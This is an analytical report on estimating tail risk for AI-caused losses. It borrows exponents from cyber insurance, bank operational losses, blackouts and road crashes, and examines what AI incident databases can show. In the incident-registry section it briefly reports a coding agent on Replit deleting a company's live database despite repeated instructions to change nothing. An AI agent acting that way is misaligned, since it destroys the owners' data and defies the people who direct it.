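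Henderson and colleagues could not measure the size of each event by adding up insurance payments, because insurers pay only the part of a loss between the deductible and the policy limit, and some claims were still open. They instead counted each event's victims, giving more weight to years in which they had fewer claims. As a check, they looked for four events from an independent list of catastrophes: the attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit, the medical payments firm Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software firm CDK Global, and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. All four rank among the ten events with the most victims.

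The fitted density exponent is 1.74, so alpha is 0.74, and an event with ten times as many victims is 5.5 times rarer. The power law's p-value is 0.524, well above 0.1, the threshold below which Clauset and colleagues would reject it. But with so few events, a lognormal could easily pass the same test. The lognormal and the power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better than the pure power law, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

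They then extrapolated from MOVEit, the event with the most victims, which they value at $2 billion. The last column of the table shows each loss divided by its return period, the average number of years between events at least that large. The result is roughly what insurers would have to set aside each year for events of about that size.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Return period in years (standard deviation) | Loss divided by return period |
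| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 (2.9) | $0.5 billion a year |
| 10 | $20 billion | 27.8 (40.2) | $0.7 billion a year |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 (621) | $1.0 billion a year |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474 (1,904) | $1.1 billion a year |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 (4,486) | $2.2 billion a year |

Henderson and colleagues call a $200 billion loss "massive but by no means crippling" and note that two natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more. Their judgment depends on stopping at the $200 billion row of the table. With an alpha of 0.74, the mean loss is infinite, and the yearly cost in the table rises with each step up in loss size instead of shrinking towards zero. An insurer can manage this by limiting the payout on every policy, but without limits no premium would be high enough.

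The return period of 206 years is also highly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. An alpha of 0.74 and a return period of 4.2 years for an event like MOVEit imply about 127 years for one a hundred times as large. The published figure is longer because Henderson and colleagues averaged the return periods from 10,000 resampled datasets, and the resamples with a large alpha yield periods of thousands of years. An insurer setting a price needs the average yearly probability instead, which depends mostly on the resamples with a small alpha and is higher than a 206-year return period implies.

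The paper does not list its authors' employers, but it uses insurance claims and encourages "other carriers and re-insurers" to repeat the analysis, which suggests that at least some of the authors work for an insurer. An insurer that sells cyber cover benefits if the risk looks manageable. This does not make the calculation wrong, and the choice of a pure power law makes the risk look less manageable.

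### From victims to dollars

The verdict on the mean also depends on how losses grow with the number of victims. Suppose the loss from an event is proportional to the number of victims to the power b. Since raising a quantity to a power divides its alpha by that power, the alpha for losses is 0.74/b:

- If b is 1, so that every victim costs the same on average, alpha is 0.74 and the mean is infinite.
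- If b is 0.7, alpha is 1.06 and the mean is finite.
- If b is 1.2, alpha is 0.62 and the tail is fatter than the count of victims suggests.

The extrapolation in the table assumes that b is 1. If b is 0.7, an event with a hundred times as many victims as MOVEit would cost only 25 times as much, or $50 billion. A loss of $200 billion would then need about 720 times as many victims, and its return period would be nearly 550 years.

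Nobody has measured b for events of this kind. The closest published value comes from the security analyst Jay Jacobs. In his formula, as Edwards and colleagues quote it, the cost of a data breach grows as the number of records to the power 0.7584. With that value, alpha is 0.98, just below 1, so the mean is still infinite. But his formula covers the number of records breached at one firm, not the number of firms hit in one event. The choice of formula also has a large effect on cost estimates. Edwards and colleagues projected that three years of American breaches would cost up to $179 billion at a flat rate of about $200 per record, and up to $19.9 billion under Jacobs's formula.

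The value of b could plausibly be below or above 1. It could be below 1 because a widespread attack may hit mostly small firms, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. It could be above 1 because customers cannot switch to a competitor when an outage stops a whole industry, and each victim may lose more than it would have lost alone. The loss per victim can also have a fat tail. If it has the alpha of 0.6 to 0.7 that Eling and Wirfs found, the alpha of the total loss is no higher than that, however the number of victims is distributed.

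Sampling error adds to the doubt. Even if all 150 or so events lay in the tail, the estimated tail exponent of 0.74 would have a standard error of 0.06. The 95 per cent range would then be 0.62 to 0.86 for victims and, with a b of 0.7, 0.89 to 1.23 for dollars. The dollar range includes values on both sides of 1, so the mean loss could be finite or infinite.

### Johansmeyer's record and the CrowdStrike outage

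The independent list that Henderson and colleagues used is the work of Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher on cyber insurance. It contains 24 events since 1998 that each caused an economic loss of at least $800 million. Johansmeyer argues that cyber catastrophes are smaller than people fear. As Henderson and colleagues report his case, natural disasters dwarf the cyber losses seen so far, and 82 per cent of the total cyber loss fell between 1998 and 2004. Only six of the 24 events occurred in the last decade. (He also advised Henderson and colleagues on their paper, so the two analyses are not fully independent.)

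The scenario studies they cite are consistent with his view, though the estimates vary a lot. Early studies put the damage from an extreme cyber attack at 0.2 to 2 per cent of gross domestic product. A later study by Eling and two co-authors applied a single method to six scenarios and estimated losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion.

Modest losses so far do not rule out a fat tail. Nine of the 24 events cost at least $10 billion, which is ten times the cost of MOVEit if MOVEit cost $1 billion. If all 24 cost more than $800 million, a power law through these two points has an alpha of about 0.39, which is lower than the 0.74 from the claims data and so implies a fatter tail. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because a researcher looking back over 28 years will find nearly all of the largest events but miss some near the $800 million threshold.

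The same nine events are hard to reconcile with the forecast, which implies about one event of that size every 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that only three of them happened after 2004, and only one if the baseline is Johansmeyer's $1.7 billion estimate for CrowdStrike. The risk may really have fallen once firms learned to patch their systems against the worms of the early 2000s, or the estimates for those years may be too high, and the list alone is not enough to tell which.

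Such estimates are uncertain even for a recent, well-documented event like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to the company's security software crashed computers around the world. Johansmeyer puts the loss at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates at least ten times as high for the United States alone. Part of the gap probably comes from what each estimate includes, such as whether a sale made a day late counts as a loss. If the outage cost $20 billion and Henderson and colleagues had used it as their baseline, the 206-year loss in their table would be $2 trillion.

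Counts of records can be just as unreliable. A breach at the data broker Court Ventures was first reported as 200 million records and later as 3.1 million. The security firm Symantec used the first figure in a widely quoted report that the number of exposed records had grown by 493 per cent in a year. With the corrected figure, the growth was 282 per cent.

An error in one event changes alpha only a little. If the 24 losses gave an alpha of 0.9, changing one of them from $1.7 billion to $20 billion would lower alpha to about 0.82, a change well within the standard error of 0.18. Errors that grow with the size of the event are worse. If compilers overstate losses by an extra factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in the true loss, a true alpha of 0.9 becomes a measured alpha of 0.77, and more data would not reveal the mistake.

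### Thefts from decentralised finance

Decentralised finance consists of lending and trading services that run as programs on a blockchain. Thefts from these services are unusually easy to measure because the transactions are public. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 601 thefts and other exploits of technical flaws between 2016 and 2026, which together cost $9.6 billion. Elem and Talmon report a power-law exponent of about 1.33, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.150 and a p-value below 0.001, which they interpret as confirming a power law.

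The result is more likely to be a rejection of the power law. The paper does not name the hypothesis tested, but it reports the distance and the p-value as properties of the power-law fit. In a test of that fit, a low p-value counts against the power law. The distance also suggests a rejection, because with 601 observations any distance above about 0.08 rejects the curve at the 0.1 per cent level. If the test was of another distribution, such as the exponential, the result rules out that distribution but does not confirm the power law.

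The paper also does not say whether 1.33 is the exponent of the density or of the exceedance probability, so alpha could be 1.33 or 0.33. Neither value fits the paper's finding that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 per cent of the losses. With an alpha of 1.33, the 50 largest of 601 losses would make up about half of the total, and with an alpha of 0.33 practically all of it.

The selection of cases matters even more. Elem and Talmon wanted to know when an emergency freeze could have limited the damage, so they left out ten collapses that no freeze could have stopped, including those of the Terra currency and the exchange FTX. This is sensible for their purpose, but those ten cost $61.8 billion, more than six times as much as the remaining 601 combined, so the exponent does not describe the worst losses in the sector.

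### What carries over to AI

The CrowdStrike outage is the best available model for a failure at an AI provider. It was caused by a defective update, not an attack, and the update reached many customers at nearly the same moment, as a bad change to a widely used AI model would. The number of victims depends on how many customers the supplier has and how many of them install the change. Judging by the cyber data, this number can vary by several orders of magnitude. However, AI providers are less varied than software suppliers, since three firms dominate AI deployment.

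The role of adversaries in cyber losses also applies to AI harms, but only to misuse. Attackers prefer large targets, and this preference accounts for much of the fat tail in the breach data. People who use AI to steal would presumably choose targets the same way, and their thefts would enter the cyber statistics anyway. Accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, are not aimed at the victims with the most to lose. The chance of an accidental error depends on how much a firm uses the system, which may or may not rise with the firm's size.

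Tail exponents estimated from cyber data also describe only the harms that people have counted. None of these datasets measures deaths or injuries, so they are no guide to AI failures in vehicles, hospitals or weapons. The breach data exist largely because 48 of the 50 American states had disclosure laws by 2015, and because a stolen file contains a definite number of records. There is no comparable count when a model makes slightly worse decisions about thousands of people.

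Cyber and AI losses may differ most in how quickly people react. Henderson and colleagues think their forecast could be too pessimistic, because people respond to a catastrophe while it unfolds. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, firms that had not yet been hit heard the news and switched off their computers, which limited the damage. They could react in time because a computer locked by malware is obvious to anyone who looks at the screen, whereas a faulty AI service can keep running unnoticed, according to the Zurich study.

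## Bank operational losses, IT projects and power blackouts as comparisons

Banks record operational losses, which resemble AI failures inside an organisation more closely than most hacking does. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts international banking rules, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal costs but excludes strategic mistakes and damage to reputation. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, list some large examples. Fraudulent trading cost Société Générale $6 billion and Daiwa $1.4 billion, Merrill Lynch paid $250 million to settle a gender discrimination case, and Bank of America lost $225 million when it failed to integrate its computer systems.

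An AI system that executes trades, screens job applicants or moves data between systems could cause losses of all these kinds, and a bank would enter them in the same records. Those records cover only the bank's own losses, so they understate the full cost of an error that also harms customers or other banks.

### Eight business lines

In 2002, 89 banks gave the Basel Committee details of more than 47,000 losses. Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk*, a Bank of Italy paper of 2004, pooled them into eight business lines and compared standard actuarial distributions with a generalised Pareto fitted above a high threshold. The generalised Pareto described the largest losses well. His estimates of alpha range from 0.72 for commercial banking to 1.18 for asset management. Six of the eight are below 1, which implies an infinite mean.

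Sources differ on how many of the six are reliably below 1. Chen and Wang count two, as does *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024). Cirillo and Taleb count three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. Commercial banking has the lowest alpha but is not among the three. By the usual formula for the standard error, ruling out a finite mean with an estimate that low requires about 145 or more tail observations. The estimate for asset management comes from 107 tail losses, and its 95 per cent range for alpha is about 0.83 to 2.0. For most lines, it therefore remains uncertain whether the mean is finite.

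Pooling 89 banks probably also fattens the tail, because large banks can lose more than small ones. A single bank's losses could be less extreme. Banks record only losses above a minimum amount, as Garzon Rozo, Crook and Moreira (2017) note in *Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas*. The missing small losses distort a curve fitted to all recorded losses more than one fitted only to the largest.

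### Capital for the worst year in a thousand

The Basel II rules of 2004 let banks calculate their operational-risk capital with their own models, under the Advanced Measurement Approach. The capital had to cover losses up to the 99.9th percentile, roughly the worst year in a thousand, but no bank had close to a thousand years of data.

Suppose a bank suffers ten losses a year above €1 million, and their sizes follow a power law with exponent alpha. The single loss it should expect once in a thousand years is then €1 million × 10,000^(1/alpha), which is €2.2 billion at an alpha of 1.2, €10 billion at 1 and €100 billion at 0.8. If the bank estimated an alpha of 1 from 107 tail losses, the 95 per cent range would be 0.81 to 1.19, and the capital needed to cover that loss could be between €2.3 billion and €87 billion.

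In 2006, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin warned about the consequences of infinite-mean fits in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. Cirillo and Taleb cite their name for the central difficulty, the "one loss causes ruin problem". When the mean is infinite, one loss can use up all of a bank's capital, and the model allows losses larger than the bank's entire value.

Cirillo and Taleb reply that no bank can lose more than it is worth. They replace each loss Y with Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)), where L is the smallest loss in the tail and H is the value of the bank. For losses far below H, Z is almost equal to Y, but Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to Z and convert the result back to Y, which gives a finite mean. In corporate finance, for example, 1 loss in 100 exceeds about €9.7 million. The average loss beyond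 that point is infinite in Moscadelli's model, so he reported the median, about €19 million. With H set at 100 billion, Cirillo and Taleb get an average of €191 million.

The average now depends partly on the ceiling instead of on data. Halving the ceiling lowers the average by 13 per cent, to €166 million, a small change compared with the uncertainty in alpha. On artificial data with an alpha of 0.8 and a true mean of 5,940, their method returns 5,922, while the plain average of 1,000 observations is 3,516. But they gave the method the correct ceiling. With a ceiling ten times higher, the same distribution would have a mean of about 9,650. Chen and colleagues caution that cutting off or thinning the tail of such a model often makes the results depend heavily on the method.

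A bank's value puts a rough limit on its own losses, but an AI failure that spreads to other firms has no such obvious limit. Cirillo and Taleb state that their ceiling does not cover losses that spread through the rest of the system.

### Why regulators withdrew the banks' models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to end banks' use of their own models. It blamed the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made capital figures hard to compare and eroded confidence in them. A key objective of the final reform, the Committee's *Basel III* (2017), is to reduce excessive variability. PwC's *Operational risk*, a summary of the reform, adds that the financial crisis showed that some firms had too little capital, and that internal models struggled with losses from misconduct and weak controls. Hinchliffe's *The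 death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?* blames the regulators as well as the banks.

In a thesis that uses loss data from banks in many countries, Leach (2022) finds that operational-risk capital ranges from 2 to 12 per cent of gross income, depending on the method.

Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*, banks instead multiply an indicator based on their financial statements by fixed coefficients, then scale the result with an internal loss multiplier. This new formula largely avoids estimating a tail. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* notes that national regulators can choose how to use loss data.

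The withdrawal is evidence about the limits of the models, but it does not confirm that operational losses have an infinite mean, because the stated reasons concern comparability and complexity. Banks had tens of thousands of recorded losses and a common definition, and their models still did not produce figures that regulators could compare. An insurer or AI developer that calculates a once-in-a-thousand-years AI loss today has much less to work with.

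### IT projects and blackouts

Many AI deployments are IT projects, whose costs sometimes run far over budget. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 5,392 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), and Chen and Wang report, based on that study, that the tail of the overruns can have an alpha of 1 or less. The study measures each overrun relative to the original estimate, so differences in project size cannot explain the tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the cause is a cascade, in which a problem in one component forces changes in the components that depend on it.

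Unrealistic budgets are another possible explanation. An overrun is measured as a ratio to the budget, and ratios become very large when the denominator is close to zero, as in Newman's argument about reciprocals. The firm that pays for an overrun can cancel the project, whereas the victims of an AI failure usually have no such option. The IT figure is therefore more relevant to the cost of installing or replacing an AI system than to the harm the system does to others.

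Blackouts are closer to a failure at a shared AI supplier. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets, including one of 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. Only about 59 of these cut off more than about 230,000 customers, and for those they estimate an alpha of 1.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The power law passes their test with a p-value of 0.62, but they cannot rule out even an exponential distribution.

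The largest blackout in those data cut off 7.5 million customers. In August 2003, less than a year after the data end, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, which exceeds the earlier record even if each customer account serves several people.

The estimate of 1.3 is well above the 0.5 that a simple critical cascade would produce. One reason may be that grid operators can disconnect a region to stop a failure from spreading. But a faulty model update can reach customers everywhere at once, so an AI provider's failures could have a fatter tail than blackouts do.

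### Road crashes, a thin-tailed case

According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, about 42,500 people died in about 39,200 fatal crashes on American roads in 2022, or 1.08 per crash. If deaths per crash followed a power law with an alpha of 1.2, close to the value for the thinnest tail in the bank data, the worst of 39,200 crashes would kill about 6,700 people. The worst real crashes kill far fewer, because a crash usually kills only people in or near the vehicles involved, and even a full bus carries fewer than a hundred.

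Every kind of loss has a maximum, and the ratio of that maximum to a typical loss limits the range over which a power law can hold. For deaths in a crash, the ratio is usually less than a hundred. For a bank worth €100 billion with typical losses of €10,000, it is ten million, so the bank's losses could follow a power law over many orders of magnitude.

The limit on deaths per event depends on crashes being separate and endangering only the people in the vehicles. A fuel tanker that explodes in a crowd can kill hundreds. The comparison with road crashes suits a self-driving car that misjudges one junction, but not a braking fault in every car of a fleet, because the resulting crashes all count as one event.

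### Borrowing a distribution

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal way to use such comparisons until AI data exist. Its example is a business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse, and delivers them. When an AI-driven robot takes over the picking, the analyst starts from a known distribution for ordinary robots, such as a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail. With a small probability ε, the outcome instead comes from a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive xi. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and xi based on how prone they think the AI is to rare failures, and adjust them as data arrive.

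Far into the tail, the thin-tailed part contributes almost nothing, so the chance of a very large loss is approximately ε times its chance under the generalised Pareto distribution. The experts' value of xi therefore determines alpha, whatever the original distribution was. For example, suppose ordinary losses are exponential with a mean of $1,000, ε is 1 in 1,000, and beta, the scale of the extreme losses, is $10,000.

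| Expert's choice of xi | Alpha | Chance of a loss above $1 million | Amount the extreme losses add to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 2.6 million | $20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 101,000 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 in 28,000 | infinite |

All three rows describe the same robot and the same warehouse records. A simulation built on any one of them will produce a fat tail with the chosen exponent, no matter how many times it is run. The result can help a firm compare workflows under a stated assumption, which is Perrier's purpose, but it is not evidence that AI losses are fat-tailed.

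Data could eventually replace the experts' guess. If the true xi were 0.5, about 35 extreme failures would be enough to rule out a xi of 1. At one extreme failure per 1,000 picks, a large warehouse would soon reach the 35,000 picks needed. A major AI provider fails far too rarely to provide this much data.

Perrier also describes a version without an added tail. The analyst assumes that the AI behaves like the system it replaced, with a Weibull distribution for example, then refits the curve to new data and tests the fit. He suggests the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is weak at detecting rare extremes. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is extreme, the true cumulative distribution differs from the fitted one by about 0.001 at most, and the test needs something like a million observations to detect that gap. The Anderson-Darling test, which he also mentions, gives more weight to the tails. Until a test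 rejects the fit, the analyst keeps the Weibull, which can be heavy-tailed but is never a power law.

### Choosing between comparisons

The next table applies the exponents from each field to 1,000 imaginary AI events, with each event's size given as a multiple of the smallest one in the tail.

| Borrowed from | Alpha | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the smallest | Largest of 1,000 events | Mean |
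| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial banking losses | 0.72 | 1 in 145 | 15,000 times | infinite |
| IT cost overruns, upper end of the estimate | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | infinite |
| Asset management losses | 1.18 | 1 in 3,500 | 350 times | 6.6 times |
| Blackouts | 1.3 | 1 in 7,900 | 200 times | 4.3 times |
| Deaths per fatal road crash | none | practically zero | less than 100 times | 1.1 times |

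The chance in the third column differs by a factor of 24 between two lines of business at the same banks. Averaging the comparisons still requires a choice, because the fattest tail dominates the average and the result depends mostly on its weight. For example, a weight of only 10 per cent for commercial banking and 90 per cent for road crashes produces a chance of 1 in 1,450, more than five times the figure for blackouts.

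Published lists of exponents are a poor guide to the weights. Chen and Wang report an alpha of 0.65 for detected fraud in firms, about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and about 1 for some Belgian fire losses. They chose their cases to show that infinite-mean models matter, so an analyst who picks from the list will mostly find fat tails.

A better reason to prefer one comparison is that the same thing limits the size of the loss in both cases. Bank losses are a good comparison for an AI agent that can trade or make payments, because the damage it does, like a rogue trader's, depends on its permissions and on how long it goes unnoticed. The trader at Daiwa hid his losses for more than a decade. Blackouts are a good comparison for an outage at a model provider, though they leave out the adversaries behind many cyber losses. Road crashes are a good comparison for machines that fail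 one at a time.

Early AI claims could test such a choice before any catastrophe happens. With an alpha of 0.72, about 19 of every 100 tail events exceed ten times the threshold, against 5 with an alpha of 1.3, so even a hundred claims could provide evidence against one of the two values. Claims that matched the chosen alpha would be weaker evidence for it, because the largest losses may have different causes from ordinary ones. Leach finds that firms that use cloud services, especially small firms, have lower costs from cyber incidents, but expects dependence on the cloud to increase tail risks as the providers become systemically important. If AI services follow the same pattern, ordinary claims would become smaller while the largest possible loss grew.

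## What AI incident records can and cannot show

Several organisations keep records of AI failures and misuse, and the largest collection holds well over a thousand incidents. These records are the closest thing to a loss history for AI itself, but most entries give neither a cost nor a death toll. An analyst can count the incidents and see what went wrong, but cannot tell whether the worst one was ten times or ten thousand times as harmful as a typical one.

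### The records and how events enter them

Several other analyses use data from the AI Incident Database. Members of the public and specialists submit news stories and other reports, and the database groups reports of the same event into one numbered incident. Incident numbers had reached 1,697 by late September 2026, although the exact count of incidents may differ. Incident 1,697 concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. This harm is clear, but it has no obvious monetary value.

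Records of some frauds include the amounts involved. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports that Cybernews researchers counted 346 incidents from 2025 in the database, including 132 frauds, 107 of which used deepfakes. Another 37 incidents involved violent or unsafe content. One was the suicide of a 16-year-old whose distress ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. OpenAI disputes the allegation.

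MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores to the same incidents. A language model reads the reports and rates several types of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with 4 meaning severe. Interactive charts show the number of incidents at each level. Only one incident scores above 1 for environmental damage. MIT says the model's scores match a consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' scores match each other, but the supporting article has not been published yet. MIT advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

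According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the MIT team recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 31 per cent higher than the Cybernews count for that year from the same database. Part of the gap probably comes from reports submitted after Cybernews finished counting, so the latest year in any such record is likely to be incomplete.

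The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically groups news articles and includes hazards as well as incidents. A hazard could cause harm but has not yet done so. The July entry *AI and Blockchain in Finance* (OECD, 2026) summarises warnings from experts in China and Europe about algorithmic errors and herd behaviour in financial markets. Software wrote the summary, and no loss had occurred. An analyst would have to remove all hazards before estimating a distribution of losses.

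*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI agents and has the strictest entry rules. Each record needs a working link and a quotation that establishes the event. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press stories and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing.

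In 336 of the 487 records, a generative system took the action itself, and in 81 of those (24 per cent) a real party suffered some consequence. That percentage depends mostly on what people choose to publish. Researchers' demonstrations and private warnings to vendors account for 285 records but only 5 cases of actual harm, while attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker account for 202 records and 179 cases. If researchers published more demonstrations, the percentage would fall without any agent becoming safer.

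RAND's report on insurability, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, also combines incident databases with federal lawsuit records, state laws and insurers' filings, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). RAND finds that misinformation dominates the incidents and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) gives totals of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits for what is probably the same study. Sellers adds that businesses that merely use AI, whose losses most insurers would cover, barely appear in the data.

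Martin Eling's *Understanding AI risk* compares four databases of incidents and lawsuits. The databases' annual growth rates range from 29.7 to 62.2 per cent, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Eling cautions that this growth reflects wider adoption and changes in reporting and database coverage, as well as any change in risk. He also finds accountability problems in 95.5 per cent of the OECD's incidents and transparency problems in 82.1 per cent, so these labels are too common to help distinguish large incidents from small ones.

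Other counts grow at different rates. The MIT figures imply growth of about 59 per cent a year. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025, or about 81 per cent a year. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025, up 140 per cent in one year.

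### Why the records do not yield a tail exponent

Neither Trout and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues fit a tail exponent, and Eling warns against reading his figures as actuarial estimates of loss. The most basic obstacle is that few entries give the size of the harm. Kumar and colleagues created a field for financial losses but left it out of their analysis because too few sources gave an amount. The insurer Allianz told IT-Online that AI's part in a loss is often hard to identify or quantify, and that some of these losses are recorded as cyber, product liability or crime claims. Based on current claims, AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, but that ranking leaves out AI losses recorded under other categories.

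The choice of sources also affects the results. One independent research site supplies more records to the Agent Incident Registry than any other source. When Kumar and colleagues removed that site's records, the share of incidents with actual harm rose from 24 to 31 per cent, and when they removed the ten largest sources it rose to 40 per cent. A tail exponent fitted to such records would also change with the choice of sources.

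It is also unclear what counts as one event. In July 2026 a court approved a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* reports that the settlement covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. It could count as one very large loss or as 500,000 small ones. The rule that all losses from one failure form one event favours counting it as one loss, but no database applies that rule to lawsuits. Similarly, the eight or more wrongful-death suits against OpenAI could count as separate events or as one event caused by a single defect.

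Fast growth in the number of incidents distorts the record in the opposite direction, making the tail look thinner than it is. Of the 939 incidents that the MIT team recorded from 2023 to 2025, 81 per cent came from the last two years. Large losses take longer to settle than small ones. For example, a group of authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the court approved the final settlement amount two years later. A young record therefore lists most small losses at full value but many of the largest with no value.

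### How selective reporting changes the exponent

Journalists are more likely to write about a $50 million loss than a $5,000 one. The effect of this preference on the tail exponent alpha follows in three steps:

- Suppose that true losses follow a power law, so their probability density falls as x^−(alpha + 1).
- Suppose that the chance of a loss being reported rises with its size as x^beta, until it reaches certainty at some size s.
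- The density of recorded losses is the product of the two, which below s falls as x^−(alpha − beta + 1).

The recorded losses therefore follow a power law with an exponent of alpha − beta below s and alpha above it. Suppose that a $10,000 loss has a 1 in 100 chance of entering the record and a $100 million loss always enters it. The chance rises 100-fold while the size rises 10,000-fold, so beta is 0.5. If the true alpha is 1.3, an analyst who fits all the recorded losses will get 0.8 and wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

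The analyst could avoid the bias by using only losses above $100 million, but only about 1 in 2,600 recorded losses in this example is that large. A database of 1,700 incidents would probably contain none, even if every entry had a dollar amount.

Selective reporting of this kind can't turn a thin tail into a fat one. If true losses are exponential, multiplying their density by x^beta still leaves a tail that falls exponentially. If they are lognormal, the recorded losses are also lognormal, with the same σ and a higher median. A beta of 0.5 would raise the median of the lognormal in the earlier comparisons from $1 million to $3 million in the record. So a record with a clear power-law tail would be reasonable evidence that the true losses have one too, but the recorded exponent could be too low by an unknown amount.

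Beta might also be negative for some kinds of loss. Trout and colleagues point out that companies have reputational reasons to hide AI failures, and that these reasons are stronger for larger failures. The recorded exponent would then be higher than the true one. Records of frauds against individuals and records of failures inside companies could thus be biased in opposite directions within the same database.

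Nobody has measured beta for AI incidents. Measuring it would require comparing the public record with a complete one, such as all the claims at a large insurer or the filings under a mandatory reporting law. If the public record contained 1 in 50 of the losses near $100,000 and 1 in 5 of those near $10 million, beta would be 0.5.

### Severity levels in place of dollar amounts

Severity scores could replace dollar amounts if each level covered losses ten times as large as the level below. Under a power law, the number of events would then fall by a factor of 10^alpha from each level to the next. A ratio of 10 between successive counts means an alpha of 1, and a ratio of 5 means an alpha of about 0.7. If the ratio grows from level to level, the tail is thinner than a power law.

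The table shows the average counts among 1,000 losses above $1 million for the three distributions compared earlier, each with a mean of $3 million. The ratios use unrounded counts.

| Size of loss | Power law, alpha 1.5 | Lognormal | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million to $10 million | 968 | 880 | 950 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 31 | 118 | 50 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
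| First count divided by second | 32 | 7 | 19 |
| Second count divided by third | 32 | 63 | more than a trillion |

The test needs at least three levels, because a power law with a suitable alpha can match any of the three ratios in the fourth row. With 1,000 losses, the test would probably distinguish the lognormal from a power law. If the first two bands hold 880 and 118 losses, a constant ratio implies about 16 in the third, while the lognormal produces about 2. The exponential is harder to exclude, because a constant ratio implies only 2 or 3 losses in the third band, and a true power law would leave that band empty about 7 per cent of the time. With 100 losses, the test would not separate any of the distributions.

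The scores in the MIT tracker are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. With unequal steps, the ratios between the numbers of events at successive levels can follow any pattern. For example, if losses follow a power law with an alpha of 1 and three levels begin at losses of 1, 10 and 1,000 units, 1,000 events would be expected to split into 900, 99 and 1. The ratio grows from 9 to 99, as it would with a much thinner tail, even though the losses follow an exact power law.

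Occasional errors by the language model distort the top severity levels most. With an alpha of 1 and tenfold steps between levels, 1,000 incidents divide into 900, 90, 9 and 1. If the model wrongly gives the top score to 1 per cent of the 900 mildest incidents, the top level has 10 incidents instead of 1, more than the 9 in the level below. This can happen even if the model's scores match an expert's as closely as two experts' scores match each other, because mild incidents far outnumber severe ones. Someone would have to check every incident in the top two levels by hand, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

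Scores also shift over time. MIT reports that "negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content have become rarer in each of the past seven years. The content may have become more harmful, or people may have stopped submitting trivial examples.

### The largest losses on record

Some losses have a published amount, and the table sorts them into categories from the Allianz report that IT-Online summarises. In a direct loss, the AI system's own output or action is the main cause. In an AI-related loss, AI matters, but the loss comes from wider legal or business issues. In an AI-accelerated loss, AI helps someone commit a crime. The deepfake video call that S&P Global describes is almost certainly the Arup case.

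| Loss | Amount | Category | Basis for the amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, approved in 2026 | $1.5 billion | AI-related | Court approval, reported by Mondaq |
| Transfer after a deepfake video call in Hong Kong, 2024 | about $25 million | AI-accelerated | News account by S&P Global |
| Sales that Wolf River Electric lost in 2024 after false statements in Google's AI search results | $25 million | Direct | The plaintiff's own figure, in a pending lawsuit |
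| Romance scam with a deepfake of an actor, United Kingdom | about £500,000 | AI-accelerated | News account by Voice&Data |
| Fake investment scheme with a false Elon Musk, Florida | $45,000 | AI-accelerated | News account by Voice&Data |
| Call with an imitation of a daughter's voice, Florida | $15,000 | AI-accelerated | News account by Voice&Data |
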